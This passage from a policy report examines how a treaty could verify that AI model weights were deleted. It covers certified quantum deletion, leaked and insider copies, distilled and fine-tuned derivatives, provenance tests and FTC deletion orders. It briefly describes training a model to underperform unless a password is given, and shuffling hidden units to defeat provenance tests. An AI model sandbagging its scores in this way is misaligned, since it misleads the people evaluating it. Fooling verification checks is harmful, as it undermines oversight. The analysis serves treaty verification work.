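The everlasting guarantee would cover only the key, so the file would stay secret only while the cipher remained unbroken. Dey and Safavi-Naini combine quantum encoding with AES, a standard cipher, and achieve everlasting deletion of the message itself, but their scheme encodes the message one bit at a time, so a terabyte would again require 10^15 qubits.

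This arrangement suits sealed deposits, such as the checkpoints that inspectors could request under MIRI's draft treaty. A developer could hand over an encrypted checkpoint with the key in quantum form, and release the information needed to read the key only if a dispute arose. If none did, the inspectors, acting as the prover, could delete their key and prove it to the developer, acting as the verifier. With Kalai and Raizes's construction, the developer wouldn't need any quantum equipment. The inspectors would still need a quantum memory that lasts for months, and they couldn't back up the key in case the memory failed.

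### Why running the model defeats the certificate

A treaty would more often need the opposite, a certificate from the developer. But a developer that trained the model had readable weights from the start. Even if another party had trained the model and delivered it encrypted, the developer would need the key to run it. It could then copy the decrypted weights and still produce a valid certificate. More qubits or better quantum memory wouldn't prevent this.

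The developer would have to use the model without having readable weights. Bartusek and Khurana describe a way to do this with homomorphic encryption. The holder calculates on the encrypted data without measuring anything, reverses the calculation to restore the original state, and then deletes it. Their guarantee assumes the holder is honest during the calculation, which a rival state can't assume about a developer. Chung and colleagues cite later work on holders that also cheat during the calculation. But running the model on encrypted data is already too slow on ordinary chips, and this method would require doing it on a quantum computer.

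Another possibility is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that people can run it but learn nothing useful from its code. Someone could in principle lend out an obfuscated model in quantum form and verify its return, an idea called secure software leasing. Chung and colleagues' method for such programs needs about four qubits per bit, or some 32 trillion for a one-terabyte model. Many of these schemes rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, which Chung and colleagues call "a strong assumption without a standard instantiation", meaning that cryptographers haven't settled on a standard way to build it, even for ordinary computers. Obfuscation also wouldn't stop a developer from recording the model's answers and using them to train a replacement.

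None of these papers estimates when such a system might exist. A sealed deposit needs a much better memory and perhaps a modest quantum computer. Certified deletion of a model in use needs both practical obfuscation, or something equivalent, and a quantum computer large enough to run a frontier model. Negotiators drafting an agreement now have no reason to count on either.

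## Stolen, shared and insider copies

An undeclared copy is a copy of the weights missing from the prover's declared inventory, whether or not the prover knows about it. Some are accidents, such as the forgotten bucket and tapes in the hypothetical inventory, but others exist because somebody wanted the model.

### Who has the copy

The developer may deliberately keep a copy of the weights and leave it out of the inventory (a hidden copy). An employee may have taken a copy without the developer's knowledge (an insider copy). Someone outside the company may also have a copy (an outside copy). This could be a thief, a government, or a business partner that received the weights legitimately and kept more than it admitted.

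Only a hidden copy requires the developer to lie. An honest developer can sign a false inventory if it doesn't know about an insider or outside copy. Evidence that the developer is sincere, such as a consistent account under long questioning, therefore makes a hidden copy less likely but hardly affects the chance of an insider or outside copy.

Whether a false declaration is a lie also depends on who the prover is. Suppose a state's intelligence service has secretly copied a model from a company on its territory. The declaration is false but honest if the company is the prover, but it is a lie if the state is the prover, even though everyone at the company believes it.

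An agreement should allow for honest mistakes. If it treated every undeclared copy as cheating, a developer that found one a year later would have a strong reason to say nothing.

### Leaks and thefts so far

The American research organisation RAND (2024) reports that a leading model's weights have leaked irretrievably at least once, and arguably twice. The clear case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared with approved researchers in early 2023. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. The arguable case is a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

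Neither leak seems to have required a break-in, since both developers had already given the weights to outsiders. Both became known because the leaker published the file. Someone who steals weights and keeps quiet leaves no such sign, so there may be more cases than these two.

The court cases since then concern secrets closely related to weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account in May 2022. Google found out in late 2023, after learning that he had presented his own start-up to investors in China, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that prosecutors first counted more than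 500 files and later more than 1,000.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. In August the judge acquitted him of espionage because the evidence did not show that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison.

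For about a year and a half, Google could therefore have signed a false inventory of those files in good faith. Weights are much larger than documents, though, and RAND assumes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Compression makes a copy quicker to move, which weakens that protection.

A lawsuit by xAI, the company behind the Grok models, involves terms similar to a small deletion agreement. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), its employees agree that when they leave they will return the company's confidential information, permanently delete any copies on their own systems, and give xAI access to those systems to check. Xuechen Li, an early engineer on Grok, signed the leaving certificate on 1 August 2025. xAI alleges that he had copied confidential material to a personal system a week earlier, and says he admitted this in writing with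 his lawyer present. According to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), xAI calls the assurances he signed false.

These are one side's allegations, and the press accounts describe code, not weights. But the case is relevant to certificates of deletion in general, because xAI had the signature and the right to inspect and still had to ask a court for help. The judge ordered Li to hand over his personal devices for forensic examination, according to Konnath (2025), in *Ex-XAI Engineer Who Joined OpenAI Must Hand Over Devices*. Such an examination can reveal a copy on a device the court knows about but may miss one on a device nobody has mentioned.

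In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in one of the company's conference rooms. While the FBI was still investigating, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. This is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI's logs would have recorded such access.

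### Who can read the weights

RAND notes that most uses of model weights do not require full read access, so a developer can let its whole staff use a model through an interface that makes copying the weights difficult. RAND also recommends reducing the number of people authorised to access the weights.

Even when few organizations hold a model's weights, they can include companies other than the developer. In October 2023 OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside the company and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. A verifier would need to know how many people at each company had been able to read the files, including those who have since left.

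The Ding case suggests how many people can have access to sensitive files. His lawyer argued that the stolen documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. A defence lawyer has an interest in stressing wide access, and technical documents usually circulate more widely than weights. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a developer can centralise its weights on secured servers, whereas know-how spreads through conversations, documents and people's memories. A developer that restricted access to its weights from the start may therefore be able to list everyone who has had access.

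### The chance that at least one person kept a copy

If *n* people have had access and each independently kept a copy with probability *p*, the chance that at least one copy exists is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Since *p* is unknown, the figures below are illustrative.

| People with access | *p* = 1 in 10,000 | *p* = 1 in 2,000 | *p* = 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 64% |
| 200 | 2% | 10% | 98% |
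| 2,000 | 18% | 63% | almost 100% |

The 64% comes from an argument by Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he doubts that any head of an AI company has 50 employees they could trust with 98% confidence not to steal the weights. Even with 50 such employees, he says, the chance of a leak would be almost two-thirds.

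One in 50 seems too high for typical staff. At that rate, almost every model that 200 people could read would have leaked, and more of those leaks would probably be publicly known by now. But a thief who wants an advantage over competitors has good reason to keep the theft secret, so the few public cases can't show that the rate is as low as one in 10,000.

It would be very hard to show that the risk was small enough for a treaty. With 2,000 people, the chance of a copy is below 1% only if *p* is below about 1 in 200,000. Showing this from experience with 95% confidence would require about 600,000 people with similar access and no thefts among them, which is more people than any AI company has ever employed.

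The formula also assumes that each person decides independently, but a foreign intelligence service might approach several members of one team, or a group of engineers might agree that destroying the model would be a mistake. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that an event like this happens. If it does, each of the 2,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping a copy, and otherwise nobody keeps one. The average chance per person is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one copy falls from 18% to about 9%. If the event has happened, however, that chance is 86%, so the verifier would learn more from investigating whether it happened than from refining the average.

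Announcing a deletion could be such an event, because it gives everyone who values the model a reason to copy it at the same time. A rate measured in ordinary times would then be too low. A developer could reduce this risk by cutting off read access before telling its staff, though people who expected the decision might already have made copies.

Equal access is an even poorer assumption. Suppose that 1,950 of the 2,000 people can only use the model through an interface, and each has a one in a million chance of having kept a copy. The other 50 can read the whole file, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance that at least one person kept a copy is then about 5%, and nearly all of it comes from the 50. A verifier with limited time should start with them, although some may be administrators who can alter the access logs.

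None of these figures includes thieves from outside or copies the developer has hidden on purpose.

### What people could reveal

People may remember an undeclared copy that records omit. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, and note that both have strong precedent. Their judgement is about AI agreements in general. For verifying deletion, the value of interviews and whistleblower programmes depends on who has the copy.

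Interviews are a good way to find copies that several people have worked with. An inspector could ask each engineer separately to list everywhere they had seen the weights stored or running, then compare the answers with the inventory. The engineers would only have to describe their jobs, without accusing anyone. A former member of the disbanded evaluation team in the earlier example might well remember the forgotten bucket. But an employee who made a copy alone would leave it out, and a developer's staff may know nothing about a copy held by a foreign government.

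Whistleblowers have exposed much larger secrets. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, described its weapons work to a British newspaper and gave it photographs. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. His case shows that one insider can reveal what a state has hidden for decades, and his punishment shows why few people try. Defectors and documents later mattered in Iraq too.

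A whistleblower programme can offer protection, money or both. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Treaty violations might produce no fines to share, so the parties would need to set up a fund. The fund would have to be large, since AI engineers can be very well paid. xAI says Li sold about $7 million of its stock in the weeks before he resigned. The reward should be for information about copies made before a fixed date, because a reward for handing in copies would give employees a reason to make them.

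An amnesty promises not to punish people who surrender what they hold. After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia combined an amnesty with compensation and collected more than 600,000 guns. Unlike someone who hands in a gun, someone who hands in a file may still have a copy of it. The main benefit of an amnesty for model weights would be learning from holders how they took the copy, who helped, and where else it went.

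If nobody comes forward during an amnesty, the verifier learns little. Suppose there is an 18% chance that a copy exists, and the amnesty would persuade one holder in ten to surrender theirs. Silence then lowers the chance only to about 16%.

### When witnesses have most to lose

The people who know most about an undeclared copy often have the most to lose by disclosing it. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer told the court that parts of its proposed order could conflict with his client's constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Anyone holding stolen weights would be in a similar position, because telling a verifier where the weights are would amount to confessing to a crime.

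Immunity from prosecution can remove that obstacle when an insider holds the copy. An honest developer also wants the copy found, and its government can offer immunity and honor it. But a holder who plans to sell the weights, or who took them on principle, may still prefer to keep them.

Verifiers can sometimes learn what they need from people who were not at the centre of a theft. Prosecutors said Ding asked a colleague to scan his badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work while he was in China. Such a colleague may not know about any theft, but has seen something odd and has much less to lose by reporting it. Purchasing staff, security guards and former partners may also have noticed small things. A reporting programme for these people should promise confidentiality and protect their jobs.

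This works much less well when a government is hiding the copy. An amnesty from that government would be worthless because it wants the secret kept, and a witness would fear for their relatives as well as their job. Another state could offer to resettle the whole family. But a government determined to keep one copy could tell only a handful of trusted people, probably those least likely to accept such an offer.

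### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer truthfully claim that every copy is gone. It doesn't know who downloaded them or whether they passed them on, which an open licence usually permits. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model for the same reason. The developer can still erase its own copies and ask hosting sites to remove theirs.

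A leak can have the same effect without the developer's consent. Meta had chosen who could receive LLaMA, but after the leak it could no longer list everyone who had the weights. Barnett thinks that if only a limited group had received a model's weights, authorities might still be able to stop further spread, though he expects it to be extremely difficult to verify that nobody in the group had made another copy.

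A developer that published weights by mistake and removed them within minutes might have a better case if the server's logs showed that nobody had completed a download. But the verifier would have to trust those logs, which the developer usually controls. If even one unknown person had completed a download, the developer could no longer say who had the model.

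## Distilled, fine-tuned and compressed derivatives

A developer can destroy every copy of a model's weights and still have a model that does the same work. To rule this out, the parties have to agree which files count as the model. They could define it as one file, as everything descended from that file, or as anything with the same abilities.

### Three definitions and seven cases

In this table, a model shares the original's ancestry if someone made its weights by altering, trimming or combining the original's weights.

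| What the developer keeps | Same file? | Same ancestry? | Same abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy in lower precision | No | Yes | Nearly |
| A fine-tuned version | No | Yes | Mostly |
| A file of differences from a public base model | No | Yes | Yes, once someone adds the base model |
| A merged model | No | Partly | Depends on the mix |
| A student trained on the model's outputs | No | No | Often a large part |
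| A stored set of outputs | No | No | None until someone trains a student |
| The training data and recipe | No | No | None until someone repeats the training run |

The definition by file is the easiest to check, because it only requires comparing hashes, but it covers none of the seven cases. Rounding every weight from one byte to half a byte changes the hash and shrinks a one-terabyte model to 500 gigabytes, but the model usually loses only a little ability, so no verifier would accept this as deletion.

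A definition based on ancestry covers the rounded copy and also fine-tuned versions, which developers make by training a finished model further on new data. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Meta's Llama 2, received another 750 billion tokens (pieces of words) of training, more than a third of Llama 2's own total. Developers also make smaller models from larger ones, as Meta did when it started its 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 by cutting down an 8-billion-weight model. The definition can therefore cover too much, because a smaller descendant of a dangerous model may be too weak to be worth deleting.

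A file of the differences between two models' weights is easy to overlook. If the developer fine-tuned a public base model, the finished weights *W* equal *B* + *D*, where *B* is the public weights and *D* the changes. The developer can delete *W*, keep *D*, and rebuild *W* later by downloading *B* again. To save memory, many fine-tuners restrict *D* to the product of two thin tables of numbers. If a layer's weights form an 8,192 by 8,192 table and the thin tables are 16 numbers wide, *D* needs 2 × 8,192 × 16 numbers for that layer instead of 8,192², or 1/256 as many. At that ratio, *D* for a one-terabyte model takes up about 4 gigabytes. An agreement would therefore have to cover any file that someone could combine with public files to rebuild the weights.

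Merging means averaging two models' weights or joining layers from different models. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, for example, contains some layers from Mistral-7B. An average that takes 90% from the deleted model is probably close to it, while one that takes 1% probably isn't. Both are descended from the deleted model, so the parties would have to set a minimum share to distinguish them.

Defining the model by its abilities would cover a student, but also unrelated models. Chinese firms have released models that rival American chatbots on some measures within weeks, according to Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*. Under this definition, a developer couldn't complete a deletion while a competitor's model with equal scores existed. A developer could also deliberately lower a derivative's scores, for instance by training it to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password.

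The claim that nothing equivalent survives covers only existing models, so it excludes the training data and recipe. A developer could still use these to recreate the deleted model exactly, since with fully deterministic software, repeating a training run with the same data, order and starting numbers produces a bit-for-bit identical file. But the developer would have to pay for the whole run again, and inspectors might notice it. Turning a stored set of outputs into a model takes far less computing than repeating the run.

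### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher":

1. The student's developer collects prompts that cover the abilities it wants.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
3. It discards wrong or repetitive answers.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the rest, one token at a time.
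5. It tests the student and collects more answers on subjects where the student is weak.

During training, the student gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the sum of −log *q* over all the saved answers, where *q* is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote.

The teacher's owner can also read the probability *p* that the teacher gave to each possible token, and can train the student to match these probabilities by reducing the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *q* is the student's probability for the same token. For example, an outsider might see only that the teacher wrote "probably", whereas the owner can also see how likely it was to write "possibly". A developer about to delete its own model can therefore distil it more efficiently than any competitor could, with no limits on its access.

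Leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). If a developer deleted its largest model, a smaller model distilled from it might remain in service.

### How much ability a student acquires

Much of the recent evidence comes from American developers who accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and said they helped to train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

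OpenAI accused Moonshot, maker of the Kimi models, of wide-scale distillation at the end of September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the American government's claims of distillation "groundless and legally unsound" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026).

The number of exchanges measures the effort put into distillation but not how well it worked. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought "significant uplift" in areas such as coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a student model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. If so, removing dangerous subjects from a stored set of outputs wouldn't make the set safe. But Anthropic published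 no scores, and it has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published a more precise comparison in its January 2025 report on its R1 model. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, about a twentieth of R1's size, on roughly 800,000 examples prepared with R1. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, the distilled model scored 72.6% and R1 scored 79.8%. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it scored 47%. This is one narrow exam, and the Qwen model was already capable before distillation. However, the dataset Alibaba allegedly collected was almost 190 times as large as DeepSeek's set of examples.

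The full cost of distillation is harder to establish. DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained through distillation, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The advisory's details need some caution because it lists GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 months after R1 came out, so only a later version of V3 could have used it.

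### What a stored set of outputs is worth

Suppose a developer deletes its model but keeps 800,000 of the model's answers, each 5,000 tokens long. At about four bytes per token, the answers take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The developer then trains a public model with 32 billion weights twice on these 4 billion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the total is 6 × 32 billion × 8 billion, or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

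This training run uses less than one six-hundredth of the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty, and the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored could finish it in about a day. A cap on training compute therefore does little to stop a developer from training a student model after the deletion. The student would probably be weaker than the original, but perhaps not weak enough to satisfy a rival state.

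Stored outputs are also hard to collect. Every customer who saved conversations has some, and resellers trade in them. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts that third-party services had recorded from Claude's users. Such purchases are hard to stop because the conversations came from legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

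Developers can make future outputs less useful to distillers. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that, in early results, its safeguards reduced the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. But such safeguards don't affect transcripts people already have, and they can't stop the developer from distilling its own model.

### Comparing weights

A verifier that can examine a suspect model's weights can test directly whether the model was derived from another. Zhu and colleagues developed two tests that use the order of a network's hidden units, the calculating elements inside each layer. Training starts from random numbers, so unit 500 in one model has no particular connection with unit 500 in an unrelated one. Fine-tuning changes the units but normally keeps them in the same order.

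For the exact test, a program pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are related, unit 1 mostly pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. The program then calculates the *p*-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well by chance. The tester sets the false-alarm rate by choosing which *p*-values count as a match. If only those below one in a million count, the test will wrongly link one unrelated pair in a million.

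Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 public models that share an architecture and found all 69 related pairs, each with a *p*-value below 10^-307. In a separate comparison, they confirmed that the Mistral model that leaked in January 2024 descends from Llama 2.

An owner can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units. If each unit's connections move with it, the model gives exactly the same answers, but its units no longer line up with the other model's. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a more robust test, which runs the same texts through both models. Each unit in these models combines the results of two calculations. The test pairs up the two models' units using the results of one calculation, pairs them again using the other, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't help the owner.

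This version has no mathematical guarantee. It gave values near zero for every related pair and evenly spread values for the 141 unrelated pairs, as a sound test should. But 141 pairs are too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of one in a million. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random starting points and compared them at four stages. One of the four values was 0.027, which would count as a match at the 5% threshold common in science. A verifier should use a far stricter threshold, which would miss few related pairs because their values are so much lower.

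To simulate a developer trying to evade the test, Zhu and colleagues retrained one block of a fine-tuned model from scratch to do the same job as the old block. They did this separately for each of the model's 32 blocks, and the test linked every resulting model to its parent. A developer could retrain many blocks at once, but that would take more computing power and begin to resemble distillation, which defeats the test completely. Zhu and colleagues count a student model as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights.

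### Fingerprints and tests on outputs

If a verifier can only send prompts to a suspect model and read its answers, it can check for a planted fingerprint. The owner creates one by training its model to respond to a secret prompt with a meaningless answer, such as a particular ten-digit number. False alarms are rare because an unrelated model is very unlikely to give that answer. Missed cases are more likely, because further training can erase the fingerprint, and a student model may never learn it if its training data didn't include the secret prompt. In a deletion agreement, the developer would also know its own fingerprint and could remove it. The verifier would have to plant one secretly in the developer's model, which few developers would allow.

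Other tests don't require any preparation of the model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on fine-tuning usually changing a model only slightly. The tester sends many varied prompts to the suspect, the original and a set of unrelated control models, then compares how often the suspect and each control give the same output as the original. Suppose that over 1,000 prompts the suspect matches the original 50% of the time and the closest control 40%. That gap is more than six times the typical random variation, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

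The controls are essential. When Zhu and colleagues compared outputs without them, a programming model derived from Llama 2 looked less like Llama 2 than two unrelated models did. An output test could therefore miss a heavily fine-tuned derivative, and with poorly chosen controls it could wrongly flag an unrelated model trained on similar data.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a suspect model descends from an original model by using the order of the original's training documents. Models tend to memorize later documents slightly better than earlier ones, so a suspect model that shows this pattern for the original's training order is probably a descendant. The test gives exact *p*-values, and a variant can show whether a text came from the original, which might help identify a stored set of outputs. But the tester needs either a large amount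 of the suspect model's text or several retrained models for comparison.

The test also requires at least part of the original's training record. It was designed for a developer that suspects someone else of using its model and so has good reason to supply the right record. In a deletion agreement, the developer is the suspect and might supply a false record. A hash commitment to the record, made during training, would reduce that risk.

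Student models are likely to become harder to trace to their teachers through their outputs. OpenAI told the US Congress in February 2026 that Chinese developers had moved to multi-stage methods that combine generated data, large-scale cleaning and further training on preferred answers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Each stage can weaken the traces of the teacher in the data.

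### The tests need a suspect

All of these tests require access to the suspect model, through either its weights or its outputs, so a verifier can't use them to find a derivative on an undeclared drive.

Comparison tests can help check the models a developer admits to having. If a developer deleted a model and released a "new" one a month later, comparing their weights could show whether it was the old one under another name. This requires reference data from the original, which the verifier would have to collect before the deletion. The verifier could record how a few layers respond to a fixed set of texts, which is all the robust test needs from the original. It could also save the model's next token for each of 1,000 secret prompts. Neither record would be enough to run the model or train a useful student model.

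A match still might not prove a violation. If the deleted model was a fine-tuned version of a public base model, Zhu and colleagues' tests would also link it to every other descendant of that base. The verifier would then have to show that the suspect model shares the changes that fine-tuning made to the deleted model.

### How much an agreement should cover

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think-tank, told Mint that by distilling American models China is "in effect, stealing the weights". If a distilled model is in effect the same as the original, a deletion agreement that extends only to models built from the original's weights leaves an equivalent model in existence.

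But a rule covering every model trained on the deleted model's outputs would apply very broadly. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot used GPT-4o's outputs to train Kimi K2. Tom's Hardware cites a newspaper report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used outputs from Kimi K2.5 as early training data for its Inkling model. If both accounts are right and K2.5 builds on K2, an order to delete GPT-4o and everything trained directly or indirectly on its outputs would cover Inkling. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Thinking Machines did anything prohibited. Mint notes that American firms commonly use distillation to make cheaper models. Any developer that trains on recent web pages will also pick up some text written by other models.

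Legal wording such as "in whole or in part" widens the coverage without defining its limit. Removing only the teacher model's influence from a student model would be less drastic than deleting the student, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists such "machine unlearning" among the field's unsolved problems.

A workable agreement would probably set a different rule for each kind of derivative. It could require the developer to delete anything that contains the original's weights or could be used to rebuild them, though a merged model would count only if it contained a minimum share of those weights. It could cover a student only if its developer used more than an agreed number of the original's outputs and the student exceeded an agreed level of ability. It could also require the developer to delete its own stored outputs, apart from the verifier's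 small reference set. Developers would have an incentive to stay just below each threshold, and the agreement would not cover students that outsiders had already made.

### What falling training costs do to a perfect deletion

Even if no copy, derivative or stored output survived, the deletion would lose value over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If a deleted model took 10^26 FLOP to train, a hundred times the draft treaty's cap, someone could train an equally capable model within the cap after a little over four years at the slower rate, or about 13 months at the faster rate.

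The developer of the deleted model could train an equivalent sooner than most, because it would still have the data and the recipe, and its engineers would remember which experiments had failed. This know-how would survive deletion, as it does when weapons are destroyed. The draft treaty would restrict research that makes training more efficient, which might slow the decline in costs, but Barnett considers progress already made almost impossible to reverse. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap as training became cheaper, or deletion would only delay an equivalent model.

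## How regulators check orders to delete data and models

Regulators already order companies to destroy AI models, usually because the companies trained them on data they had no right to use. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to a 2019 case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, brought against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. These model deletion orders are the closest existing equivalent to an agreement to delete weights. The company does most of the checking itself and has to swear that it has complied.

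### The certificates Facebook collected

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, an academic, ran a survey app on Facebook that gathered data on tens of millions of people, most of whom had never used the app. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, which used it to train algorithms for targeting advertisements. In December 2015 the *Guardian* reported on the company's use of Facebook data, and Facebook then removed the app and told everyone who had the data to delete it. Over the following year or more, Facebook collected signed certificates of deletion from Kogan, Cambridge Analytica, and Christopher Wylie, who had left the company in 2014.

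Wylie later said that he only had to tick a box, sign the form and post it back, and that nobody checked his computer. Cambridge Analytica said it had done an internal audit to make sure that the data, everything derived from it and all backups were gone, and had then given Facebook its certificate.

Wylie went public in March 2018. *The New York Times* reported that it had seen some of the raw data, and later that month Britain's Channel 4 News reported seeing Cambridge Analytica data on about 136,000 people in Colorado. The data still existed after Facebook had accepted several certificates of deletion, though these reports don't prove that Cambridge Analytica lied when it signed.

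Facebook then hired forensic examiners, who arrived at Cambridge Analytica's London office on 19 March 2018. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data-protection regulator, asked them to leave because they might compromise its own investigation. The ICO needed a warrant to enter, and its officers didn't begin their search until the evening of 23 March. The ICO had announced its plan to search days earlier, which gave the company far more time than it takes to copy or erase a terabyte of data.

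In October 2020 the ICO told Parliament that it had seized 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. It had also found that the company was drawing up plans to move its data abroad to avoid scrutiny. Such a search can show much about what a company kept on its own machines and what it meant to do next, but the ICO took two and a half years to give a final account of this one.

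The ICO had already fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018, partly because the company hadn't done enough to make sure those holding the data had deleted it.

### What the FTC's orders require

The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica, issued in November 2019, gave the company ten days after the order took effect to destroy the Facebook data and any work product, including algorithms and equations, that came from the data "in whole or in part". That wording covers most of the derivatives discussed in the previous section. Within the same ten days, the company had to give the FTC a sworn list of everyone it had shared the data with, including their addresses and telephone numbers. It had 30 days to submit a sworn statement that it had destroyed everything.

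The order made an exception for material held by a government agency, and named the ICO. If the ICO had the data, Cambridge Analytica had to destroy it within ten days of getting it back, but could keep it for as long as an agency asked it to.

By then Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy, and little of the company was left to comply. The FTC notes in its opinion that its lawyers had discussed the case with the bankruptcy trustee. If the trustee signed the sworn statement, the signer had presumably never worked with the company's systems.

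Kogan and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, had settled separately. The law firm DLA Piper (2019) explains that the settlements let the FTC and the foreign regulators it works with ask later recipients of the data to delete it too. A request is weaker than an order, but the regulators would know which recipients to contact.

The second case concerned Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that the company trained face-recognition software on those photos after misleading users about their control over this. It also alleged that the company kept photos from closed accounts after leading users to believe it would delete them. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied these allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* distinguishes the photos from the "face embeddings", which are lists of numbers computed from a face, and from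 the models. The third case was against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children.

| Company | What it had to destroy | Deadline | Other people involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | The Facebook data and anything derived from it | 10 days | Sworn list of everyone who had received the data |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos from closed accounts | 30 days | None specified |
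| Everalbum, 2021 | Face embeddings made without consent, and all models built with users' biometric data | 90 days | None specified |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Models built with children's data | 90 days | Notice to parents, who could consent to the companies' keeping the data |

All three orders require a statement under penalty of perjury, which carries up to five years in prison under US federal law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports that WW and Kurbo also had to tell the FTC how they had contacted parents and how many accounts were involved, and confirm that they had destroyed the information from accounts without consent. Investigators can compare the number of accounts with other records, which they cannot do with a bare statement that "the models are gone."

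The FTC has since used similar wording against the camera maker Ring, the education company Edmodo, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the antivirus company Avast and several sellers of location data. Ring's 2023 order excuses it from deleting a model if deletion is "technically infeasible", which Ring itself was best placed to judge. Rite Aid's 2024 order went further than the earlier ones in dealing with outsiders, requiring the company to instruct anyone who had received its data to delete the models they had trained on it. The FTC has not always required companies to delete models, however. When it charged Amazon in 2023 with unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings, it restricted the future use of such recordings but let Amazon keep the models it had already trained.

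### What the FTC checked

The FTC has considerable powers to check a company's statement. It could copy Cambridge Analytica's computer equipment at its own expense and demand the passwords. It can require Everalbum to produce records and further sworn reports within ten days of a request, and its staff can pose as customers. They can also interview anyone connected with the company who agrees to talk, and who may bring a lawyer. These powers last for at least 20 years.

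There appears to be no public record of the FTC using any of them for a forensic inspection of a deletion. The FTC may have made checks that it didn't publish, but the public evidence in each case comes from the company.

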